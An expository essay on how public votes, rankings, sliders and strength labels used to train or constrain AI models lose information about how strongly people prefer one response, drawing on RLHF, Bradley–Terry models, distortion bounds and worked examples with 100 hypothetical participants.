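# Preference intensity and interpersonal comparability in public ratings of AI behavior

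## What do public ratings of AI behavior record, and what do they leave out?

A person's preference is which option they would rather have, and its intensity is how much better that option is for them than the alternative. The difference matters for AI because companies and researchers now ask members of the public how AI systems should behave, and use the answers to write rules for those systems or to train them. Most of these exercises collect votes, or choices between two responses a system might give, so a participant who finds the rejected response slightly clumsy counts the same as one who finds it cruel.

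### Three ways of asking

In the simplest format, people agree or disagree with a statement. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used this format to draft a constitution, a list of written principles that a model learns to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults cast 38,252 votes on statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". Participants could answer "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure", and could add statements for others to vote on.

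The researchers then sorted the voters into two opinion groups based on their votes. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement needed a score of 0.723 to enter the constitution, so one with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would just miss, at 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which approaches AI training through legal theory, calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". That is a little rough, because the multiplication lets a small group keep out a statement that most of its members reject. But the method protects people who vote alike, regardless of how much they care. If a fifth of each group disagrees with a statement, it scores 0.64 whether those people find it intolerable or merely a bit off. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, even though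 Huang and colleagues interpret a pass as neutrality or indecision.

When developers train models, they more often ask for comparisons. Paid annotators typically see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a longer version of this task that OpenAI gave the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects and ranked four candidate responses to each. Ranking four responses without ties amounts to six pairwise comparisons. To test its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses by the Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time, and OpenAI changed some passages of the Spec where they disagreed.

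A participant who ranks response C above response D may think D is nearly as good or much worse. OpenAI's participants could also mark a response as unacceptable, but this doesn't show how much they preferred one acceptable response to another, or one unacceptable response to another. OpenAI lists as a limitation of the exercise that people judged each difference in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Participants also didn't have to show what they would give up to get the response they preferred on a particular prompt.

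The remaining format, a rating on a scale, can record how much better one response is than another. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold conversations with 21 language models and rate the responses by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100, hidden from participants so that they would not anchor on it. The researchers chose a slider partly because it lets people express preference intensity, and partly because ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. To rank the 21 models, they counted head-to-head wins with a tie threshold of 5 points, so a lead of 10 points counted the same as a lead of 80. In a separate analysis of how well a chosen model would serve a population, they averaged the raw ratings. The data are still used, for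 instance in *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on fitting models to individual users.

In OpenAI's exercise, the same participants also rated criteria for a good response from −10 to +10 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). A positive rating meant "do this", a negative rating meant "avoid this", and the magnitude stood for how much the participant cared. To score a response, the researchers take each criterion it satisfies, multiply the average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and add up the results. A criterion that 16 people rate at +5 on average therefore contributes 10 (5 times 2), as much as a criterion that a single participant wrote in and rated +10. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct way to combine the ratings, and that the choice of rule affects how far a few people with strong preferences can move the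 score.

Some consultations on AI don't ask about a model's behavior. *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter*, by France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, reports 6,122 respondents to an online consultation that closed in January 2026 and covered the public's expectations and priorities for AI and digital technology. Companies also don't always consult the public. Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for Claude that same month after consulting more than a dozen external reviewers, including law scholars, a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said that Anthropic does not present the document as "flowing from the governed". Some ballots give each participant a limited budget to spend on votes, including the quadratic ballots that some AI consultations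 have tried.

### From answers to a reward model

The public exercises above mostly shaped documents. Huang and colleagues reworded the winning statements as instructions beginning "Choose the response that" and trained a model to follow them. The votes therefore selected the principles but were not used as training data. OpenAI's participants influenced the wording of the Spec.

Human answers enter training more directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fitting a language model to human judgments. As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, annotators choose the response they prefer from each pair. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices by giving each response a score, then adjusts the language model so that its responses score as highly as possible. Comparisons by the public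 can replace the annotators', and Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to allow this.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance of choosing one response over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and e is the constant 2.718. Equal scores give A a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives it 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives it 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. When many people compare the same two responses, the lead that fits best is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes, so a split of three to one yields a lead of about 1.1. The program computed that lead from vote counts, and no participant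 reported how much better A was, though the number looks like a measure of that.

### Utility and its units

Votes, choices and rankings provide ordinal information, which covers only the order of options. Cardinal information is about the relative size of the gaps between options for one person. For example, a participant's step from the middle response to the best might be twice the step from the worst to the middle. Economists and philosophers represent such facts with utilities, which are numbers for how good an option is for a person, or how good it is according to that person's preferences.

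Utility scales, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, have an arbitrary zero and unit. If utilities of 0, 1 and 3 describe one participant's view of three responses, then 10, 20 and 40 describe it equally well, because in both lists the second gap is twice the first. The unit makes no difference to one person's choices, but it matters when someone adds that person's utilities to another's.

Interpersonal comparability is the possibility of saying that a gap is larger for one person than for another. Even perfect cardinal information about every participant does not provide it, since a gap of 10 for one and a gap of 3 for another may be the same size in different units. Kirk and colleagues concede that their slider carries "less interpersonal comparability than ordinal preferences". A ranking contains no strengths to compare, so they presumably mean that "I prefer A to B" means much the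 same from everyone, while two people who think equally well of a response may leave the slider at 70 and at 95. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which argues for collecting cardinal data, raises the same difficulty. It uses money values that five annotators assigned to more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and warns that pooling several people's values risks improper normalization. Normalization rescales each person's utilities by a fixed rule so that they can be added. The CoVal score averages the raw ratings without rescaling them, so one person's 10 counts exactly as much as anyone else's.

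### What intensity is not

Several other quantities pass for intensity in practice, and a questionnaire can easily measure one of them by mistake.

Confidence is the quality most commonly confused with preference intensity. A person can be certain of preferring the shorter of two recipes and hardly care, while a patient may be unsure which of two answers about a treatment is better but know that the choice matters a great deal. Ghafouri and colleagues use the strength of a signal to mean its stability, which is whether people give the same answer when the researcher repeats or rewords the question, and many people do not. In a study of two datasets, one of them PRISM, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So a rating of 95 from someone with no settled view is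 poor evidence of a strong preference. Stable answers don't prove that a preference is strong either, since people can hold mild tastes for a lifetime.

Extremity is where a view lies in the range of views people hold, which is separate from how strongly they hold it. A participant who wants an AI system to give both sides on abortion takes a middle position, but may be furious at a response that takes sides. Another may believe that AI systems should never discuss abortion, but not mind much when one does. Similarly, it is a mistake to treat ratings near the end of a slider as strong preferences. Someone who rates two responses 96 and 98 thinks highly of both but barely prefers one to the other.

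People can consider a topic important without strongly preferring one response to another. Most people care a great deal about a question on suicide, for example, but may still find two careful responses to it equally good. OpenAI's participants rated how important it was to get each prompt right, and chose "very important" in about half of their assessments, but each rating applied to all four responses at once and so doesn't distinguish between them. PRISM offers some evidence that the qualities people rate as important in general are a poor guide to their particular choices. Before the conversations, participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100, but those ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons the same people later gave for preferring a particular model. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the task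 may partly explain the weak correlation.

Preference intensity is hardest to separate from the size of the quality difference between two responses, which doesn't depend on who reads them. If one response dates a medieval battle correctly and the other is off by a century, the second is much less accurate, but a reader with no interest in the battle loses almost nothing by getting it. Two responses can also differ by a single insulting word, and the reader it insults may strongly prefer the one without it. A slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect" asks people to grade a response, so its scores probably reflect both quality and intensity. In PRISM, scores were closer together when both responses came from the same model and were more similar. That fits a measure of quality, but weaker preferences between similar responses would produce the same pattern.

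### One hundred participants

Suppose that 100 participants compare two ways an AI system could respond when a user asks for jokes about religion: making the jokes (behavior A) or declining (behavior B). Sixty participants prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility each, and forty prefer B to A by 3 units each.

A majority vote picks A, by 60 to 40. Adding up the gains picks B, because choosing A gives its supporters 60 units in total and choosing B gives its supporters 120. A reward model trained only on these people's choices would give A a lead of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40, and training would push the system towards the jokes. The votes and the lead would be the same if each of the forty preferred B by only a tenth of a unit. B's total would then be 4, and A would win under either rule.

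Suppose the organizers learn the 1s and the 3s. They still need to know whether a unit is the same size in both groups. If one of the minority's units is worth k of the majority's, B's total is 120k and A's is 60. The totals are equal when k is one half, and the sum picks A instead of B when k is smaller.

Averaging slider ratings treats a point from one person as equal to a point from any other, even though people may use the slider differently. If 60 people each rate behavior A 10 points above behavior B, and 40 people each rate B 30 points above A, the average favors B by 6 points. If those 40 people felt the same way but used the slider more sparingly, marking the difference as 12 points, the average would favor A by 1.2 points. Better questions might reveal more about how strongly people feel, but philosophers and economists still dispute whether there is any fact about how the strength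 of one person's preference compares with another's.

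## Can strength of preference be recovered from how often people choose an answer?

Choices might reveal strength of preference because people don't always choose the same option. A participant who slightly prefers the religious jokes will sometimes pick the refusal instead, after a careless reading or in a different mood, but one who strongly prefers the jokes hardly ever will. If people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, then how often they choose an option is evidence of how strongly they prefer it.

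To turn this into a formula, one can apply the Bradley–Terry model to a single person's utilities instead of a reward model's scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the person's utilities, and β is the person's sensitivity, or how sharply their choices respond to the gap between those utilities. At a sensitivity of 1, someone with a gap of 1 unit chooses the option they prefer 73% of the time, and someone with a gap of 3 units does so 95% of the time. Anyone who knew the sensitivity and observed enough of the person's choices could solve the formula for the gap.

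### The 100 participants, wavering

Sixty of the 100 participants prefer behavior A by 1 unit and forty prefer behavior B by 3. Suppose they all choose in the way the formula describes and share the same sensitivity. The share of comparisons that A wins then depends on that sensitivity:

| Sensitivity (β) | Majority members choose A | Minority members choose A | A's share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
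| 0.1 | 52.5% | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 45.8% |
| 1.57 | 82.8% | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | almost never | 59.6% |

At a sensitivity of 1, participants choose B more often than A, even though 60% of them prefer A. A's supporters choose against their own preference more than a quarter of the time and B's supporters rarely do, so a reward model trained on these choices would score B higher. At a sensitivity of 5, hardly anyone chooses against their own preference, so A wins, as it would under majority rule. The winner changes from B to A at a sensitivity of about 1.57.

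The method works at low sensitivity (β) because the logistic curve is almost straight around zero, where each unit of utility moves the probability by β/4. On a straight line, A's share would depend only on the average utility gap, which is −0.6 here (60 units for A minus 120 for B, divided by 100 people). A's share should therefore be about 0.5 − 0.15β, and at a sensitivity of 0.1 it is. At a sensitivity of 1, the same formula gives 35%, well below the actual 45.8%, because the curve flattens before it reaches the minority's gap of 3 units.

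So choices reflect the strength of people's preferences, provided that people waver a lot. Asking participants in a consultation to read carefully and think before they answer should improve the data, but it would probably also raise their sensitivity, making it more likely that the minority's stronger preference disappears from the result.

Choice frequencies also can't identify a participant's sensitivity, β. They depend only on β multiplied by the gap, so a participant with a gap of 1 and a sensitivity of 3 behaves like one with a gap of 3 and a sensitivity of 1. Choice frequencies therefore measure each person's gap in units that depend on that person's sensitivity. Giving everyone the same β assumes that these units are equal across people, and the choices can't test this assumption about interpersonal comparability.

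### What else produces the same frequencies

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives a counterexample to inferring importance from frequency. One pair of responses differs only in an obvious spelling error, while another contrasts accurate health information with dangerously wrong medical advice. People would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equally large. Small differences between the rates could in principle separate the pairs, since 99% corresponds to a score difference of 4.6 and 99.9% to one of 6.9, but telling those two rates apart takes many hundreds of repeated comparisons. And if people click the wrong button even 1% of the time, no pair can get much beyond 99%, however important the difference between the responses is.

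Preference datasets contain far fewer comparisons than that for any one pair of responses. They typically contain only one, as the same paper points out, and one choice isn't enough to estimate how often people would choose each response. In practice, reward models pool similar pairs, but they then treat variation between pairs and between people as if it were one person's inconsistency.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) question more generally whether wavering between answers consistently tracks strength of preference. A patient who is unsure which answer about a treatment is better will waver and so look indifferent, however much the choice matters. Zhao and colleagues add that even if the relationship were consistent, a developer would have to know its form in advance, and for the most part no one can verify the noise model.

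Whether choice rates can reveal strength of preference depends heavily on the form of the choice model. In one variant of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing a response is its utility divided by the sum of the two responses' utilities. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 on one question then produce a 75% choice rate, and so do utilities of 0.09 and 0.03 on another, although the gap is ten times smaller. Under this variant, a researcher who knew the formula and had unlimited choice data still could not tell which question matters more.

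Combining different people's answers is the hardest of these problems to avoid. A three-to-one split may arise because everyone mildly prefers A and picks it three times out of four, or because three quarters of people are certain of A and one quarter are certain of B. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) note in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the mathematical psychology behind the Bradley–Terry model concerned individuals. Even if each person's choices fit the model, the group's combined choices in general do not.

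This can change which answer has the larger total. At a sensitivity of 1, the 100 participants choose A in 45.8% of comparisons, and B has the larger total. A different hundred people, of whom 40 prefer A by 4 units and 60 prefer B by about 2.1 units, would also choose A in 45.8% of comparisons. But A would have the larger total, because its supporters stand to gain 160 units and B's supporters about 127. If each person answers once and anonymously, the two groups produce the same data. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two options, at least two types of people and any continuous rule linking gaps to choices, no method can determine from anonymous comparisons which option has the higher average reward.

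### The two-prompt proof

Choices can be insufficient even when only one person's preferences count, so disagreement between people is not the only problem. Theorem 4.1 of *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* shows that no algorithm whose only input is a set of ordinal comparisons can return the most preferred model for every possible preference and every possible set of models to choose from.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, model 2 writes the better poem, and they are otherwise identical. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but the first values the medical improvement at 3 and the better poem at 1, while the second values them at 1 and 3. The first developer should therefore choose model 1 and the second should choose model 2. But when they compare responses to each prompt, they give identical labels,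 no matter how many comparisons they make. An algorithm that receives identical data and the same two models must return the same model to both developers, so it is wrong for one of them.

The theorem concerns a single preference, which the paper takes to be the developer's, and the paper says it is not about aggregating preferences across people. This makes the result more troubling for public ratings, because it applies to each participant even before their ratings are combined. A participant who has ranked responses to 20 prompts has not revealed which of those prompts matter most.

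The theorem applies only under two conditions. The first is that the developer faces a trade-off. A developer who could build a third model with both the good medical answer and the good poem could choose it without knowing how strong people's preferences are. Trade-offs seem to be common in training. In the paper's run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, the model fitted 27 of 100 held-out examples worse at the end than at the start.

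The theorem also assumes that people never waver in their labels. If the two developers wavered as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, with a known and equal sensitivity, the first would waver less on the medical question and the second less on the poem, so their data would differ. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the argument from wavering. The case against that argument depends on the spelling example and the other doubts about noise.

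Zhao and colleagues also don't rely on disagreement between people, but they ask how large the loss can get. They treat a pretrained model as a set of circuits, or ways of answering, and further training as learning which circuit to use for each query. Each query then resembles a voter and each circuit a candidate. They measure the loss with a concept from voting theory called distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that it may deliver only half of that.

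They prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some set of utilities makes the distortion grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of circuits. This holds even with a correct comparison of every pair of circuits on every query. The proof assumes far more possible queries than circuits or internal representations, so the model cannot route each query to its ideal circuit. Allowing people to waver doesn't necessarily help. In the variant where only the ratio of utilities matters, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of circuits. This bound is larger partly because it lets some queries be worth more in total than others, whereas the square-root bound holds even if the utilities for each query sum to 1.

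Theorem 4.1 establishes that an algorithm will sometimes pick the wrong model, but that model might be only slightly worse than the right one. Zhao and colleagues' bounds show that, at least in the worst case, it is more than slightly worse. However, their circuits are a simplified picture of a language model, and nobody can count them, so the bounds don't give a figure for any real system.

### How much average utility can choices lose?

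Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, return to a population whose members disagree, under the conditions most favorable to the argument from wavering. Every participant chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same sensitivity, and the number of comparisons goes to infinity. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which is itself a choice of common scale. The analysis covers one prompt with a fixed list of responses.

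Dividing the 100 participants' gaps by 3 puts them on this scale. The majority then get a utility of 1/3 from A and 0 from B, while the minority get 0 from A and 1 from B. The average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so a method that picks A achieves half the possible average utility, a ratio of 2. Because the gaps are a third of their original size, the sensitivities of 1 and 5 become 3 and 15.

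Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each participant answers one comparison and the list of responses is long, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and about 2.53 at β = 5, and for large β it approaches β/2. The proof constructs a population whose choices contain no usable information. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from each of the other responses and 0 from the special one. The minority is just large enough that every response wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other. At β = 5, with a tiny utility of 0.01, the minority is about 2.5% of the population. The special response then has an average utility of 0.0247 and each of the others 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53. But because every comparison is an even split, swapping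 the labels of the responses would change nothing in the data, so no method can find the special response except by luck.

The formula measures how much the logistic curve flattens. If the curve stayed as steep as it is at zero, a gap of 1 would change a minority member's choice probability by β/4, or 1.25 at β = 5. A probability can't change that much, and on the real curve the change is only 0.493. Dividing 1.25 by 0.493 gives 2.53.

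If participants answer two or more comparisons each, a sufficiently elaborate method might identify the special response from patterns within each person's answers. The bound then holds only for methods that assign a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses, to any response that loses to every other response head to head. Most voting rules that theorists consider reasonable meet this condition, including the ones that correspond to current training methods.

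### Borda counts and Nash learning

One of those rules is the Borda count, which here scores each response by the share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives in the dataset. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell observed that when people with differing preferences supply the comparisons, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO therefore both push a model towards the Borda winner.

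A Borda score depends on how often an answer wins, regardless of the margin. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of reader. One type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another has the reverse preferences, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones 1, yet the medium summary has the highest Borda score. However, at a sensitivity of 1 it wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, so training that keeps a model near its starting point would barely favor it.

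The error can also go in the opposite direction. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one way of answering is the best on two queries out of three and useless on the third, while another is a close second on all three. The Borda count picks the first, although the second can be more useful in total. They suspect that this is how preference data discourage models from rechecking their own reasoning, which helps across many problems but seems unnecessary on any single easy one. In their test on 50 questions, the judge mostly preferred correct answers without rechecking, though the judge was a language model, not a human annotator.

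Borda scores also depend on which alternatives the organizers include. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes out ahead, even with infinite data and the same people holding the same preferences.

Gölz and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose first that there is no limit on how far training can move the model. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the general lower bound, or about 6.4 at β = 5. With three or more responses, the distortion also always exceeds that lower bound. It is at least about 3.5 at β = 5, and at least roughly β when β is large.

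In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model from the reference model (the model before this stage), usually by penalizing KL divergence, a statistical measure of the difference. Under such a limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. The example that shows this has three kinds of response, a, b and c. A tiny minority wants only b. Everyone else loves c, gets a little (1/β) from a, and gets nothing from b. Almost all the comparisons are between c and either a or b. The majority choose c so consistently that their mild preference for a over b hardly shows, while the minority's votes lift b above a. The reference model almost never produces c, and the limit prevents training from changing that, so the choice is between a and b, and RLHF selects b.

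At β = 5, a's average utility in this example is about 3 times b's, and at β = 10 it is about 220 times b's. These ratios require a very lopsided dataset, with about 88,000 near-copies of c at β = 10. The result also requires the compared responses to differ sharply from the reference model's usual output, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. If organizers choose the responses in a pair together instead of independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound.

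Nash learning from human feedback, a proposed alternative, does not use scores. It searches for a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model within the permitted distance from the reference model. Those other models include the one with the highest average utility, and winning at least half the time against it guarantees a certain fraction of its utility. That fraction matches the lower bound exactly, whatever the utilities, the sampling of pairs, the number of comparisons per person or the permitted distance.

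| Method | No limit on departing from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person and many responses | At least 2.53 at β = 5 | At least 2.53 at β = 5 |
| RLHF, pairs drawn independently | Between about 3.5 and 6.4 at β = 5 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| RLHF, pairs drawn together | Can be unbounded | Can be unbounded |
| Nash learning | 2.53 at β = 5 | 2.53 at β = 5 |

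These figures are worst cases, and the outcome for the 100 participants is much better. With only two responses, Nash learning picks whichever wins more comparisons, just as RLHF does. Both pick B at a rescaled sensitivity of 3. At 15, both pick A and deliver half of the possible utility, while the bound allows less than a seventh. So Nash learning doesn't help the minority in this example, and its advantage appears only with three or more responses. For a realistic value of β, Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might choose their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time. This implies a β of about 4.6 and a guarantee of about 2.34 for Nash learning.

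The same analysis applies to public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, people submit a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and pick the response they prefer. The site ranks the models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. The top model may therefore be one whose responses people often prefer, but only slightly, rather than the one that serves users best on average.

### Knowing who answered

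Much of the loss comes from anonymity, and knowing a little about who gave which answer recovers part of it. Suppose everyone in the two crowds that both give A 45.8% of comparisons answers the question twice, wavering independently each time. In the original hundred, about 32% of people choose A both times, and in the other crowd about 39% do, so the organizers can tell the crowds apart. Shirali and colleagues use a similar idea to improve DPO. They match each comparison with another by the same person, estimate how much the gaps vary across people, and use that estimate to make an approximate correction to the training objective. Repeating a question helps only if people choose afresh rather than remember their first answer.

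If every type of person labels every comparison, choices are in principle enough to recover the average exactly. Shirali and colleagues construct an objective that leads to the best model given enough data, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. To see why agreement is so informative, suppose the 100 participants are sampled in panels of three majority members and two minority members, each with a sensitivity of 1. A panel's gaps add up to −3 (three units for A, six for B), and unanimous panels choose B over A by a ratio of e^3, or about 20 to 1. The logarithm of that ratio gives the size of the total gap, even though nobody reported a strength. However, fewer than 2% of panels are unanimous, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no objective of this direct kind can use the remaining data and still guarantee the right answer. The alternative is to train a separate reward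 model for each type, which takes more computation and storage.

These calculations assume that everyone has the same sensitivity. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) instead treats sensitivity as a random quantity and learns its distribution while training the model. When a choice contradicts the model's current scores, the formula puts more weight on low sensitivities, so that choice changes the model less than it would under a fixed β equal to the average. If the data contain no variation in sensitivity, the distribution narrows and the method behaves like ordinary DPO.

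They tested it with two small open models on three datasets, including PRISM. They report that aggregate performance rose by 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B, with the largest gains where the inferred variation was greatest. On PRISM, the trained model also separated preferred from rejected responses more clearly when the researchers gave each demographic group equal weight, but the overall average changed little.

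This is some evidence that a single fixed sensitivity fits human choices badly, but much weaker evidence that the method recovers preference intensity. The learned distribution still comes from binary choices, and it describes how sensitivity varies across comparisons without identifying whose preferences are strong. On a single comparison, a careless participant and one who strongly disagrees with the others can give the same answer, and the formula discounts both.

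Zhao and colleagues suggest asking some questions about strength directly, such as having participants flag an especially poor response or state how much better one response is than another. They cite a result from voting theory that a modest number of these cardinal questions keeps distortion below a fixed constant. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. The guarantee depends on the answers closely reflecting people's actual utilities.

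## Do labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" supply what is missing?

The simplest way to find out how strongly people prefer a response is to ask them. After choosing between two responses, a person adds a strength label to show how much better the chosen one is. Meta's annotators for Llama 3, a family of language models from 2024, had four labels: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". For MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, annotators called each preference clear or slight. Training requires numbers, and developers have converted labels into numbers in several ways, which don't all give the same winner for the 100 participants.

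### From labels to scores

Some developers use labels only to decide which pairs to discard. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs with the top two labels, which it treated as equivalent. Weak preferences are presumably more often mistakes, so this may be reasonable when paid annotators judge quality. In a public consultation, it could reverse the result. Suppose the sixty participants who prefer the religious jokes (A) say "slightly better" and the forty who prefer the refusal (B) say "much better". Only the forty answers for B would remain. B would also win unanimously if 99 people slightly preferred A and one person strongly preferred B.

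A margin keeps every pair but demands a larger score gap where the label is strong. Training makes a total loss as small as possible, and with a margin m the loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. With m = 0 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the model currently scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one. If the annotator said "slightly better" and the margin is 0, the loss is −ln σ(1), or 0.31. If the annotator said "much better" and the margin is 3, the loss is −ln σ(−2), or 2.13, and the score gap would have to reach 4 to bring it down to 0.31. The slope of the loss determines how hard a pair pulls on the scores. It is 0.27 for the "slightly better" pair and 0.88 for the "much better" pair, so the latter pulls about three times as hard.

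A margin loss responds to the strength of preferences but doesn't add it up, because no pair can pull harder than 1. When the two scores are level, even a pair with no margin pulls at 0.5, so one strong label can offset at most two weak ones, and a minority smaller than a third cannot win however large its margins are. A larger minority can win. Suppose 40 of 100 participants rate B "much better" and the other 60 rate A "slightly better". With margins of 0 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", B ends up 0.48 ahead. If the margins instead equal the participants' utilities, 1 and 3, A ends up 0.40 ahead, almost exactly where plain votes put it. Multiplying both of these margins by a common factor doesn't help B.

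A developer can add up preference intensity by multiplying each pair's loss by the value of its label. A "much better" with a value of 3 then has the same effect as three identical comparisons, so the forty count as 120, and B leads by ln(120/60), or 0.69.

Liu and colleagues propose treating a label as a probability of agreement instead. Their suggested instructions define "slightly better" as meaning 75% of the population would prefer that response. The model is then trained toward a score gap that predicts 75%. The result depends on whether people follow the instructions. If participants report their own feelings, the majority's labels count as 0.75 for A and the minority's as 0. The average is 0.45, so B's score is 0.20 higher. If they follow the instructions and know the population well, all 100 will estimate that 60% prefer A, whichever response they prefer themselves, and A's score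 will be 0.41 higher.

The method's only assumption about labels is that they average out to the share of people who prefer the response. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition in England where 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged within a pound of the truth. They prove that, under this assumption, training on labels has the same expected loss as training on plain votes, so both would produce the same model with unlimited data. Labels make a small sample less noisy, but the method's design prevents them from adding information about how much anyone cares.

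In every row of this table except the last, the same people hold the same preferences and give the same labels:

| Treatment of the labels | Resulting lead |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | A by 0.41 |
| Discard "slightly better" | B, by as much as training allows |
| Margins of 0 and 3 | B by 0.48 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | A by 0.40 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | B by 0.69 |
| Probabilities of 75% and 100%, from people's own feelings | B by 0.20 |
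| Probabilities, from accurate estimates of agreement | A by 0.41 |

### What labels have added in training

Meta trained reward models for Llama 2 (2023) with margins based on annotators' ratings. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially when the two responses were easy to tell apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished as it collected more data. If the labels mostly reduce noise, the improvement should diminish in this way, because more data also reduces noise.

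Liu and colleagues found clearer gains in a simulation. They trained two small reward models on labels with two, three or five grades, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with two grades to 81.0% with five. However, the researchers used a larger reward model to generate labels that would satisfy the averaging assumption, and human labels may not satisfy it.

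*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) tested human labels of preference strength from MultiPref, which has 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per comparison. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons by strength, without assigning numbers to the labels, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order in the gaps between its scores. Because it ranks an annotator's answers only against that annotator's other answers, it doesn't matter if one person says "clear" more readily than another. If a comparison has nothing to be ranked against, the method uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

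Across 30 training runs, using stated strength improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). If the labels had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 41% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that self-reported strength is noisy and that many comparisons were unusable because the method can only rank answers with different labels.

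They also tried two signals that require no extra question. One was response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. With simulated response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match the ordinary loss. It performed poorly with the real response times from MultiPref, perhaps because those times included answering other questions.

The other signal, agreement among the four annotators, worked much better. It raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer comparisons. But in a public consultation, agreement can be a misleading measure of how strong people's preferences are. The 100 participants split 60 to 40, so a method that ranks comparisons by agreement would treat their preference as weak, even though 40 of them have a strong preference. Questions on which people disagree and care deeply are presumably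 among those a consultation most needs to find.

Instead of using labels, Chittepu and colleagues show an annotator two preferences, such as a over b and c over d, and ask which is stronger. If the annotator picks a over b, the current score gap between c and d serves as the margin for a over b. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of this kind determine a person's utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. This is complete cardinal information about one person, but it still does not allow comparisons between people.

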